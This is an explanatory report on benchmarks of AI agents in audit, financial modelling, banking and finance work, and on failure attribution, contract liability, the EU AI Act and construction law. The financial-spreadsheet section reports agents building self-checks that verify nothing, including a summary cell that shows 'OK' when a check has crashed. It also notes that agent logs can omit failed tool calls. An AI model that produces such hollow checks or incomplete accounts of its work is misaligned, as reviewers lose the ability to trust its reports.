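| GPT-6 Astra | 91.0% | 43.6% | 13% | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.0% | 28.9% | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.9% | 27.5% | 18% | 44% |

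The first three scores support different decisions. A firm deciding whether agents should write first drafts can look at the share of criteria met. If an auditor will check every line anyway, a draft that misses one criterion in 24, as Opus 5.5's did on average, probably saves time. The share of fully correct attempts helps the firm plan that auditor's workload, since about three in ten of Opus 5.5's workpapers would need a correction. The auditor would still have to check all of them, because nothing marks which ones are right.

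For a firm that wants to stop checking some workpapers altogether, the relevant figure is 44.4%, the share of tasks that Opus 5.5 got right in all eight runs (20 of 45). Only those tasks are candidates, and even for them eight successes are weak evidence, because an agent that fails 30% of the time on a task still has about a 6% chance of passing eight times in a row. Huang and colleagues also warn that their criteria cover only a sample of each workpaper, so one that passes may still contain errors elsewhere.

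Most of the drop from 95.8% to 69.2% comes from requiring a task to meet every criterion. If Opus 5.5 met each of ten criteria 95.8% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten about 65% of the time. If its attempts were also independent, it would have got only about 5% of tasks right in all eight attempts. It did far better because its failures clustered, as they did in Kelly and colleagues' test. It got 20 tasks right every time, 19 some of the time and 6 never.

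### Easy and hard workpapers

Pass rates varied widely by type of workpaper. They are averages over all eleven models, and the times are auditors' estimates for doing the same work by hand.

| Workpaper | Time by hand | Attempts fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 2–4 hours | 94.5% |
| Accounts payable | 4–6 hours | 68.2% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 56.1% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 54.2% |
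| Debt | 3–5 hours | 52.1% |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 6–10 hours | 16.9% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 7.6% |
| Accounts receivable | 6–10 hours | 4.2% |

Auditors compared the agents' workpapers with their own and found four recurring types of error. In one, an agent made a change without checking what else it affected, for instance adding figures to a table where they were wrongly included in the column total. In another, an agent stopped searching too early. One agent read a shipping cutoff schedule, didn't find the detail it needed and concluded that nobody had provided it, although it was in the full shipping log.

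Agents also relied on weak evidence. To confirm what customers owed, some used a cash receipts report prepared by the client when they should have used the bank statement. They also tended to fill in items they should have left open. One procedure covered transactions after the year-end, for which the client had supplied no records, and agents completed the section with transactions from the year itself.

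Giving an agent fewer files would not reliably prevent these errors, because an agent that received only the cutoff schedule could not have found the shipping log. Instructions about which evidence to prefer and when to write "not provided" might help more, though Huang and colleagues did not test them separately.

Ten models also took a review test. For each task, all ten received the same completed workpaper, produced by a randomly chosen model, and had to correct its errors while preserving what was right. Before review, 13 of the 45 workpapers (28.9%) were fully correct, compared with 28 (62.2%) after Opus 5.5's review. No other reviewer raised the share above 46.7%, and GPT-6 Astra's review added only two correct workpapers. Some workpapers scored lower after review, which the simple review formula does not account for.

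Opus 5.5 got 69.2% right when it started from a blank template, so it did no better correcting another model's draft than writing the workpaper itself. The same was true of Grok 4.6, which got 46.7% after review and 47.2% from a blank template. Each reviewer ran only once, and a difference of seven percentage points is about three workpapers. Still, a firm with access to a strong model may do better to have it write workpapers than check a weaker model's.

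The models' ranking also depends on how long they reason. GPT-6 Astra's 43.6% was at medium effort. It got 23.6% of attempts fully right at low effort and 71.1% at maximum effort, slightly above Opus 5.5 at medium effort. The cost per attempt rose from $1.32 to $8.27.

The agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes, depending on the workpaper, compared with hours for an auditor, but the auditors' estimates leave out senior review and any rework. Agents tended to explain at length how they reached an answer but leave the conclusion unclear, which made their workpapers slower to review. Huang and colleagues had too few auditor-completed workpapers to estimate how often auditors get them fully right.

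### Financial models without a template

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested agents without giving them a template. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, contains 101 tasks in which an agent receives instructions, assumptions and a list of questions, and must design a spreadsheet model that answers them. The longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. An attempt counts as accurate only if every answer is right.

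The best agents solved most of the easy tasks. The top agent was accurate 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% on the hardest group. Poeltl and colleagues also graded whether another person could read, check and reuse the spreadsheet. When agents had to be accurate and meet this standard, the best one, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of all tasks.

| Main cause of a wrong answer | Share of inaccurate attempts | Example |
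|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Error in building the model | 11% | Including 45 loan payments when there should be 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

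The mix of causes differed between stronger and weaker agents. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of inaccurate attempts by agents running on Claude and GPT models, and building and delivery faults caused 13%. For agents running on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make far fewer errors in building or delivering a model, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgement.

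The second half of that conclusion is less certain. The shares add up to 100%, so each failed attempt seems to have been assigned a single main cause. If a weaker agent misread the task and also delivered a broken file, the attempt might be counted only as a delivery failure, which would hide the misreading. Either way, most of the strongest models' remaining errors are in spreadsheets that calculate correctly from a wrong premise, and a formula checker won't find them.

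Having agents vote on an answer may not catch these errors either. One task required a model of a company's finances on each of 3,653 days and answers to 130 questions. For one question, seven agents gave the balance of an equity account, 933.6 million, instead of the required cash-flow movement, 26.4 million, so a panel of those agents would have agreed on the wrong number. Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly, but its financial model still failed the quality standard because the dates and ten-year horizon were fixed and the model broke when key inputs changed substantially.

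Many agents added checks to their own spreadsheets, but these often verified little. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. Grok 4.6 built a summary cell that showed "OK" unless another cell contained the word "FAIL", so it also showed "OK" when a check had crashed. A reviewer who trusted that cell would have approved a model whose checks were not running. Dozens of workbooks from several agents had similar faults.

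### Several files from one agent

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, such as valuing a company and presenting the result to a client. The tasks took bankers 5 hours on average and up to 21. Many require several files that must agree with one another, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a written report. Bankers wrote the scoring criteria, an average of 150 per task.

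The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 16% of jobs in a single attempt and 13% in all three attempts. A pass required a score roughly equivalent to a banker's rating of "needs light edits" or better. In a separate assessment, bankers rated none of the models' work as ready to send.

Inconsistency was a common fault. In one slide deck, a company's revenue for the last twelve months was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The second figure was labeled "2025A", for actual 2025 results, so the two may have covered different periods, but the slides were supposed to show the same number. This resembles an integration failure, even though one agent did the whole job in one session, so keeping all the work with a general assistant doesn't guarantee that the parts will be consistent.

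Some spreadsheets also made later inconsistencies likely. Claude Opus 4.6 typed most of the key values directly into its financial models where it should have used formulas. If a banker then changed an assumption, those values would not update, and neither would any slide that used them.

A program could check whether a figure matches across the spreadsheet, slides and report, but a matching figure can still be wrong. In a merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. If the slides and report had both repeated the resulting revenue figure, the program would have found no mismatch.

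Lau and colleagues did not test whether limits on context contribute to these inconsistencies or whether teams of agents would do better, but they suggest that future work should examine both. They ran two of the models in three open-source harnesses, and each model's average score varied by no more than about two points across them. Poeltl and colleagues saw much larger differences in pass rate when the same model ran in different commercial products, although accuracy changed less. Their pass rule includes layout and ease of reuse, which a product's built-in instructions can easily affect. The banking results predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so current models would probably pass more of the jobs.

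### A purpose-built finance agent

*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a specialised product, Microsoft's Finance Agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot, with general models. The questions covered a company's ledgers, the performance of public companies and short business profiles. The paper measured accuracy only on the 100 ledger questions, such as how much a customer owed on a given date, because only those had a definite answer on record.

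| System | Accuracy on ledger questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.77 | 0.69–0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.33–0.47 |

All the researchers work for Microsoft, which built both the benchmark and the winning agent. They developed the two together and added questions in response to evaluation results. They acknowledge that their agent benefited from exposure its rivals did not have. Nomic's construction benchmark raised a similar concern.

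The test conditions also favoured a fast, specialised system. Every system had 60 seconds for each ledger or company-performance question, so GPT-5.5 ran at low reasoning effort and the Claude models ran without extended thinking. The Finance Agent had instructions written for the accounting system, while a general model had to work out which ledger records to request. GPT-5.5 typically made nine or ten tool calls per ledger question.

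When Pauli and colleagues raised the general models' reasoning effort to its default level, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.26 lower with a 60-second limit than with a five-minute limit, a loss more than twice its gap to the Finance Agent in the main test. This loss can't be added to GPT-5.5's main-test accuracy of 0.67, because the descriptions of the experiment are inconsistent about which effort setting the 60-second runs used. Opus 4.7, for example, has an accuracy of 0.27 in these runs and 0.56 in the main results. But the gap between the Finance Agent and the general models narrowed on most measures when the general models had more time.

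The business profiles gave similar results. Every system had five minutes for these, and the Finance Agent was about level with the best general model on citations, clarity, relevance and structure. It covered the subject in more depth but was worse at dating its figures. A company that needs answers during a conversation may therefore have good reason to buy the specialised agent, but these results give it much less reason to do so for work that can wait five minutes.

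### Supplier invoices and tax records

A smaller test compared cheap and expensive models on one bounded job. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, written for the World Economic Forum in August 2026, MIT's Rui Yang Teo describes a system of agents that investigated 44 supplier invoices containing errors and passed any it could not resolve to a person. Teo says the work, a master's project, took place at a Fortune 100 healthcare company.

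Of the 44 invoices, the most expensive combination of models resolved 40 (91%), a budget combination resolved 42 (95%) and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure involved duplicate invoices, which the agent had to identify by weighing five competing rules. According to Teo, the most capable model gave equivocal answers on borderline matches that a more constrained one flagged.

This is weak evidence that cheaper models are better. The best and worst combinations differ by only four invoices, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125 on an exact test of the paired results). The measure also counts invoices that the system resolved without help. If hedging meant asking a person about a possible duplicate, a finance department might prefer that to a system that confidently pays the same bill twice.

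When the project kept the expensive reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the invoices, computation per invoice rose by about 68% because the reasoning agent had to clean up poorly extracted text. A firm that tests each bounded agent separately would miss this increase.

The project also used the same invoices to compare agents working in a fixed order with an arrangement in which a supervisor checked each output and could send it back. The supervisor made the system slower and used more computation, yet both arrangements resolved exactly the same invoices. The invoices had clearly defined errors, so retries had little to fix. Teo expects that retries could matter more for ambiguous cases.

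*Priced, not passed* (2026) tested systems for auditing Brazilian tax records and priced their errors at the fines the law would impose. The cheapest system gave the model an even narrower role, using a vision model only to transcribe scanned pages while a fixed set of rules did the audit. In most scenarios, adding an agent's own findings to strong rules raised the total cost because the agent raised too many false alarms. Training models on verified examples did not solve this problem, as they learned to write perfectly formatted reports but reported no findings of their own.

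### Task size and its confounds

In these results, models were not always reliable on small assignments. The journal-entry and receivables workpapers were both single tasks with the same tools, yet the models' average pass rates were 94.5% and 4.2%. Pass rates were generally lower on workpapers that take people longer, but length may not be the cause, since longer workpapers may also need more evidence from different sources or have more criteria to meet.

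Differences in the number of criteria make comparisons between benchmarks especially misleading. By the same arithmetic as before, an agent that meets all ten criteria on a workpaper 65% of the time would meet all 150 in an average banking job about 0.2% of the time. Partly for this reason, Lau and colleagues and Poeltl and colleagues both use more lenient pass rules, so their 16% pass rates aren't comparable with Opus 5.5's 69.2% or with each other.

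None of these studies compared one agent doing a whole financial job with a team of agents dividing the same job, using the same model, tools and computation. The investor-transactions test came closer, but ordinary code did part of the team's work. The invoice project compared two multi-agent designs and did not test an agent working alone.

One small trial by Huang and colleagues varied the scope of the job. They asked ChatGPT's desktop application, running GPT-6 Astra, to complete all eight workpapers for one company, and it got four fully right. The same model averaged 4.4 out of eight when it did those workpapers as separate tasks in the simple harness. The scores are close, but they don't isolate the effect of combining the tasks, because the application also had to work mainly by mouse and keyboard, which took 283 minutes compared with 65 in the harness. The application ran only once,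 so the trial could have missed a real effect of one or two workpapers in either direction.

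## Tracing an error to an agent and passing liability along contracts

When a mistake causes a loss, a firm has to find out where it arose and who must pay for it. Bounded agents seem to make this easier, because each has a defined job and the record names the agent that performed each step. But this record is useful only if an investigator can identify the step where the mistake arose and some company has agreed to be liable for it.

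### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and marking the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The experts were looking for the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define by asking what would have happened without it. For agent *i* acting at step *t*,

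Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting the mistake turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise.

If several mistakes have Δ = 1, the earliest is the decisive one.

The first wrong step may not meet this definition, because a later step may correct it or it may have no effect on the result. Suppose an agent misreads the width of a fire door, corrects it from the drawing, and then leaves the addendum out of its requirements list. The misreading came first, but the omission caused the wrong doors to pass.

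The step where a mistake becomes visible can also mislead, because the mistake may have happened earlier. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another made the decisive error at step 16 by overlooking a film in it, and the wrong count appeared at step 19.

In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for an error processed the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step where the error occurred processed the log step by step and was right 14.2% of the time.

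Methods published in 2026 are much better at finding the step where an error occurred. DeFA maps how each step used information from earlier ones. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result through handoffs and repeated details, so that the model reads less irrelevant text. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps compared with 22 in Who&When. The paper also introduces RCTA, which checks whether an agent introduced an error or inherited it from an instruction.

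| Method and model | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 methods, GPT-4o | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| RCTA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LongRCA | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Finding the agent that caused an error is easier than finding the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. On LongRCA, always naming the agent most often at fault in each group of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time, so an accuracy of 51.1% is a modest improvement.

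Strong general models show the same gap. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 5 with a plain prompt named the right agent in 82.1% of failures from hand-built systems but the right step in only 35.7%. The percentages imply that the test used just 28 logs.

Some published scores are much higher, but they come from errors that researchers planted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step for 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of natural failures in another benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains part of the difference. In two of the systems with planted errors, a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning on its own found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. It could not have compared a claim with earlier evidence, so it must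 have relied on wording that revealed the planted errors.

A tool that names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases can help an investigator decide where to look first, but its output alone would be weak evidence in a dispute between two vendors.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

People also disagree about where a failure began. When pairs of annotators labelled the same LongRCA failure, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper therefore recommends reporting several possible causes, with reasons for each.

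Even when everyone agrees on the facts, which agent is held responsible can depend on the rule for assigning blame. *LongRCA Bench* attributes a failure to the step that introduced an error that was never repaired. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the error and missed it, the paper assigns the failure to that agent.

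Suppose the fire-door team had a fourth agent whose job was to check the requirements list against the addendum. Under the first rule, the agent that wrote the list is responsible for the wrong doors, while under the second, the checking agent is responsible. A firm can reduce this ambiguity by writing down beforehand which agent or person must check what.

Neither rule works well for an integration failure. If a beam is too weak for the cooling unit above it, a stronger beam or a lighter unit would have prevented the problem, but the original choices of beam and unit were not necessarily mistakes.

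There is little evidence that using more agents makes the faulty step easier to find. Chen and colleagues included one single-agent system, SWE-Agent, and treated its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. Their main method found the right step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with about 31% in two multi-agent systems. The comparison is rough because the systems did different tasks. But a firm that uses one general assistant from one vendor does not have to establish which vendor's agent made the mistake.

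### Testing a cause by running the work again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log cannot show whether an event caused a failure or just happened in the same run. They recommend restoring the system to a saved point, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agent continue. For the fire doors, a firm could restore the third agent to its starting point, add the addendum's change to its list and see whether it finds the six wrong doors.

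A saved state has to be complete to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states at a low failure rate and 20 of 24 at a higher one. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences never changed the final grade, so their practical effect is unknown.

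A firm may be unable to repeat a run exactly if the model is hosted on a vendor's servers. It could instead run each version many times and compare how often the mistake occurs.

### What the record must contain

Chen and colleagues measured how much tracing an error depends on complete records. With full records, their main method found the right step in 30% of 220 failures. That fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without the system's configuration as well. They also judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be traced reliably from the agents' outputs alone.

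For the fire-door check, a useful record would contain the following.

| Record | What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact documents and instructions each agent received | Whether the first agent had the addendum |
| Versions | Document revisions, model, prompts and tools | Whether something changed between two runs |
| Permissions | The files each agent could open and the actions it could take | Whether the third agent could have checked the addendum itself |
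| Handoff notes | The full text of each list, with its sender and recipient | Whether the mistake was already in the list |
| Approvals | Who approved the result, when, and what they had in front of them | Whether a person had a fair chance to catch the mistake |

The harness should also save the raw results of every tool call, because an agent's own account of its work may not mention that a file failed to open.

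Permissions can change who is at fault. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent that proposes a purchase above its budget. If the system recorded the budget correctly and blocked the purchase, the fault lies mainly with the agent. If the system's description of the task omitted a valid accessibility rule, the fault may lie in that description. The paper's classification allows a main cause and contributing causes, which suits a dispute better than assigning all the fault to one source.

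A firm can keep these records only if it has access to them. The international law firm Clifford Chance warns in its article *Agentic AI* (2026) that older technology contracts often give customers no right to see an agent's logs or to demand the supplier's help with an investigation. A firm that uses several vendors needs those rights in every contract, since one missing log can hide the handoff where the error began.

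### Why the software cannot pay

An AI agent cannot be held liable for a mistake traced to it, because under present law only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can owe damages. The agent owns nothing, cannot enter into a contract on its own account and cannot be a defendant. Lawyers also use "agent" for a person or company that acts on another's behalf, but software does not become an agent in that sense just because a vendor calls it one.

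In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, began consulting on a draft statement about liability for AI harms in English law. The draft also starts from the position that AI has no legal personality.

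The claim must therefore be against a company or person that supplied, configured or used the software, or that promised the result.

### How a loss moves along the chain

A client usually sues the firm it hired, because that firm promised the work. If the firm promised a particular result, it cannot normally escape liability by showing that a subcontractor or software vendor caused the problem. It has to compensate the client and then try to recover the money under its contracts with those suppliers. For each claim, it must show what the supplier promised, how the supplier broke that promise and what loss followed.

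The client can rarely recover its losses directly from the vendor. The two have no contract with each other, so the client usually cannot sue for breach. It could claim negligence, but English law and most US states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial, with exceptions such as when the vendor took on responsibility directly to the client. If the firm in the middle goes bankrupt, the client may have nobody else to sue. In UK construction, parties often address this with a collateral warranty, a separate contract that gives the client direct rights against a subcontractor. A vendor of standard software is unlikely to sign one.

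The vendor's contract also limits what the firm can recover. Clifford Chance describes four common problems:

- Vendors often give no useful warranty, meaning a promise about the quality of the product. They supply software "as is" and tell customers not to rely on its output. If an agent approves the wrong payment, the customer may bear the loss even if it configured the agent correctly.
- Indemnities, which are promises to reimburse particular losses, are usually narrow. They may cover a claim that the software infringes someone's copyright but not a claim that an agent gave a client bad information.
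- Contracts often exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which are the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause.
- A cap limits the vendor's total liability, often to the fees the customer has paid.

The article draws on the firm's experience and does not count how many contracts contain each term. Some limits on liability are unenforceable. In some countries, for instance, a company cannot exclude liability for a death that its negligence caused. Customers with expensive or custom-built systems may be able to negotiate higher caps and broader indemnities, while buyers of standard products often cannot.

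Mismatched terms cause further losses. A firm might promise its client a coordinated design while its vendors promise only access to their software. Or the client might have six years to sue while a vendor deletes its logs after 90 days. Lawyers try to avoid this with back-to-back terms, which repeat the main contract's obligations in each contract below it. Such terms are hard to get from a vendor that offers every customer the same contract.

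### A 2 million loss and two capped vendors

Suppose a developer hires a design firm for an office building. The firm uses two bounded agents from different vendors and pays each vendor €50,000 a year. Vendor A's agent sizes a roof beam for the 3-tonne cooling unit listed in its documents. Vendor B's agent later selects a 4-tonne unit, which meets the building's cooling requirement and follows the agent's instructions. Each output passes its own check, but the beam cannot carry the 4-tonne unit.

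The developer loses €2 million, made up of €600,000 to strengthen the roof and €1.4 million in rent because the building opens late. It recovers the full amount from the design firm, which had promised a coordinated design. (Professional duties and insurance could change who finally pays, but this example leaves them out.)

The design firm then turns to its vendors, whose contracts each cap liability at one year's fee. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if the firm had also hired an integrator, a company that promised to make the two outputs fit together and whose liability was capped at €1 million.

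| Situation | Most the design firm recovers | Least it has to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vendor broke its contract | €0 | €2,000,000 |
| One vendor did | €50,000 | €1,950,000 |
| Both vendors did | €100,000 | €1,900,000 |
| The integrator did, but its contract excludes the lost rent | €600,000 | €1,400,000 |
| The integrator did, and its contract covers the lost rent | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

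Without an integrator, the outcome in the first row is the most likely. Vendor A can point out that its agent used the weight it received, and Vendor B can point out that nobody told its agent to check the beam. Perfect logs would help both vendors, because they would show that each agent followed its instructions. Even if the firm could prove a breach, the legal costs might exceed €50,000.

Replacing both agents with one general assistant would not necessarily help. If its vendor charged €100,000 a year and capped liability at that fee, the firm could still recover at most €100,000. The firm would have only one company to pursue, and it could argue that the assistant had both documents and should have noticed the conflict. But if the vendor supplied the assistant "as is", it may not have promised to find such conflicts.

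The design firm would gain much more from a contract that makes someone responsible for the combined result. The two integrator rows show that a higher cap is not enough unless the integrator has the money or insurance to pay.

No published court ruling or official legal statement appears to settle how to divide a loss like this one. The Air Canada case concerned one company and its own chatbot. In 2024, a US federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against a hiring-software supplier with which they had no employment relationship. That was a preliminary decision under discrimination law, so it offers little guidance on a financial loss from two conflicting designs. A court would probably start by asking who had agreed to make the designs fit together.

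### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. In the example, the two vendors are providers and the design firm is a deployer.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and ensure that it logs events automatically. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for a building defect that appears years later. The provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers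 about the information and technical access it needs. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it can become subject to the provider's duties.

Companies do not have to meet most of these duties yet. Samsami explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as evaluating workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and the bans on certain uses since February 2025.

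The duties depend on what a system is for. Samsami applies the Act to a construction platform with five agents, which a contractor bought in a single purchase:

| Agent's job | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Checks specifications | Transparency duties only |
| Assesses the condition of a bridge | Outside the high-risk list |
| Assigns workers and scores subcontractors | High-risk |
| Monitors site safety | High-risk, and inferring workers' fatigue may be prohibited |
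| Forecasts cost and schedule | No duties under the rules Samsami reviewed |

Bounded agents make responsibility clearer here because a firm can classify each one separately and name a person to oversee it. A firm that used one general assistant for all five jobs would have to classify each use and might find it harder to keep the uses separate.

The Act does not set rules for who compensates whom. Authorities can fine a company that breaks it, but the fine does not go to the client. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI in 2025, so national contract and negligence law still governs most business losses.

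### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

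Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover purely financial or business losses, property that the owner uses exclusively for work, or data used for professional purposes. Neither the developer nor the design firm could use it to recover the €600,000 for the roof or the €1.4 million in rent.

If nobody noticed the weak beam and it fell on a visitor, the visitor could sue a software vendor without having a contract with it, and the vendor's €50,000 cap would not limit the claim. A court could order the vendor to disclose evidence, and could presume that the software was defective if the vendor refused. If both vendors were liable for the injury, the visitor could recover the full amount from either.

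The visitor would still have to link the injury to a defect in the software, which would be difficult if each agent did what its vendor had designed it to do. But the directive requires courts to consider how a product can be expected to work with other products. A vendor that sells an agent for use alongside other companies' agents may therefore find it harder to argue that the agent's output was acceptable on its own.

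## Who answers for an error in construction and engineering

Construction contracts usually specify who must produce each document, check it and build from it. Those duties stay with the same people when an AI agent does some of the work, but how a professional uses the agent can determine whether they have met their duties.

### One missed conflict

Suppose the hospital with the forty fire doors also has a brick outer wall, tied to the frame with steel brackets. The specification requires stainless steel brackets, but the structural drawings show galvanised ones, which are cheaper and rust sooner. The architect has an agent compare the documents before issuing them, and it misses the conflict. (General agents averaged 39 out of 100 on such conflicts in AEC-Bench.) The subcontractor installs galvanised brackets, and two years later an inspector finds rust.

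Replacing the brackets costs $900,000. The owner would have paid $60,000 more for stainless steel in the first place, so its loss is $840,000.

In a traditional US arrangement, the owner signs separate contracts with the architect and the contractor. The architect hires the structural engineer, and the contractor hires the subcontractor.

| Party | What it owes, and to whom | What it would probably argue |
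|---|---|---|
| Owner | Adequate drawings and specifications, to the contractor | It relied on the architect |
| Architect | A competent, coordinated design, to the owner | A careful architect could have missed the conflict |
| Structural engineer | A competent structural design, to the architect | The architect never sent the final specification |
| Contractor | Work that follows the contract documents, to the owner | It followed the drawings |
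| Subcontractor | Brackets that match its subcontract, to the contractor | The contractor approved the product |
| Software vendor | Working software on the vendor's terms, to the architect | It never promised to find every conflict |

The owner can sue the contractor or the architect, because it has contracts with both. The contractor's best defence is the Spearin doctrine, named after a 1918 US Supreme Court case, under which an owner implicitly promises that the plans it supplies are adequate. The defence fails if the contract says that specifications override drawings, because the galvanised brackets then breach the contract. It may also fail if the contractor knew about the conflict or should have noticed it.

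The architect's approval of the brackets might not protect the contractor either. Under the general conditions of the American Institute of Architects (AIA), approving a submittal does not excuse a deviation from the contract unless the contractor pointed it out at the time.

If the contractor's defence succeeds, the owner has to show that the architect was careless. The architect may then claim against the structural engineer. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that AI adds the software developer to this chain of claims. The architect would probably recover little from the developer, because most vendor contracts cap the vendor's liability.

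Frantz Ward's *AI Is Already on Your Project. Your Contract Doesn’t Know It* (2026) states the general position that a party that uses AI to meet its obligations bears the risk of the AI's mistakes. For the brackets, that party is the architect, who had a duty to coordinate the documents whether or not an agent was used.

### Standard of care

An architect or engineer must by law use the skill and care of a reasonable member of the profession in similar circumstances. Lawyers call this the standard of care. Architects and engineers do not normally promise a perfect design, so the owner has to show that a competent architect would have found the conflict between the specification and the drawings.

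Somji (2026), in *AI in Construction Contracts*, argues that disputes over an agent's error will depend on whether the professional's reliance on the agent was reasonable. An architect would have a fair defence if they had tested the agent on past projects, knew what it tended to miss and checked those items by hand. That defence would be much weaker if they had stopped checking by hand because the agent's reports looked thorough.

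A negligence claim against an architect based only on not using AI would be hard to win today. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025) explains that the legal standard compares professionals with their peers, not with the best available technology. In a 2025 survey that Samsami cites, 45% of more than 2,200 construction and property professionals reported no use of AI. But use is growing quickly. Samsami also cites a survey of US construction firms in which the share using AI or investing more in it rose from 44% to 61% in a year. The Clark Hill article suggests that refusing to use AI may soon be comparable to refusing computer-aided design.

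Little case law supports any of this guidance. Frantz Ward and Clark Hill reason from ordinary contract and negligence principles, and neither cites a court decision about an AI tool on a construction project.

### Design-build and fitness for purpose

In a design-build project, the owner hires one company to design and construct the building. If the hospital used this arrangement, that company would be responsible for resolving the conflict over the brackets. It could not use the Spearin doctrine against the owner, because the defective drawings would be its own. It still might if the conflict came from preliminary designs the owner supplied. The architect and engineer would usually work for the design-builder, which would have to recover its loss from them.

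Some contracts also require the finished work to be fit for its purpose. This is a promise about the result, so the owner does not have to show that anyone was careless. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON*, a 2017 UK Supreme Court case, a contractor had designed foundations for an offshore wind farm using an international standard that contained a serious error. The trial judge found that the contractor had not been negligent, but it still had to bear repair costs of €26.25 million because its contract also required a design that would last 20 years.

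A court could treat an AI agent's error the same way as the error in that standard. If the contract promised a wall that would last 50 years, the design-builder would not have a defence just because it had chosen a good agent and checked the agent's work carefully.

The main contract forms set different standards for the contractor's design duty. The 2024 design-and-build contract from JCT, which publishes the most widely used British building contracts, limits the duty to reasonable skill and care. NEC4, another British family of contracts, offers that limit as an option. FIDIC's Yellow Book, which is common on international projects, requires the finished works to be fit for their intended purpose. US design-build contracts vary.

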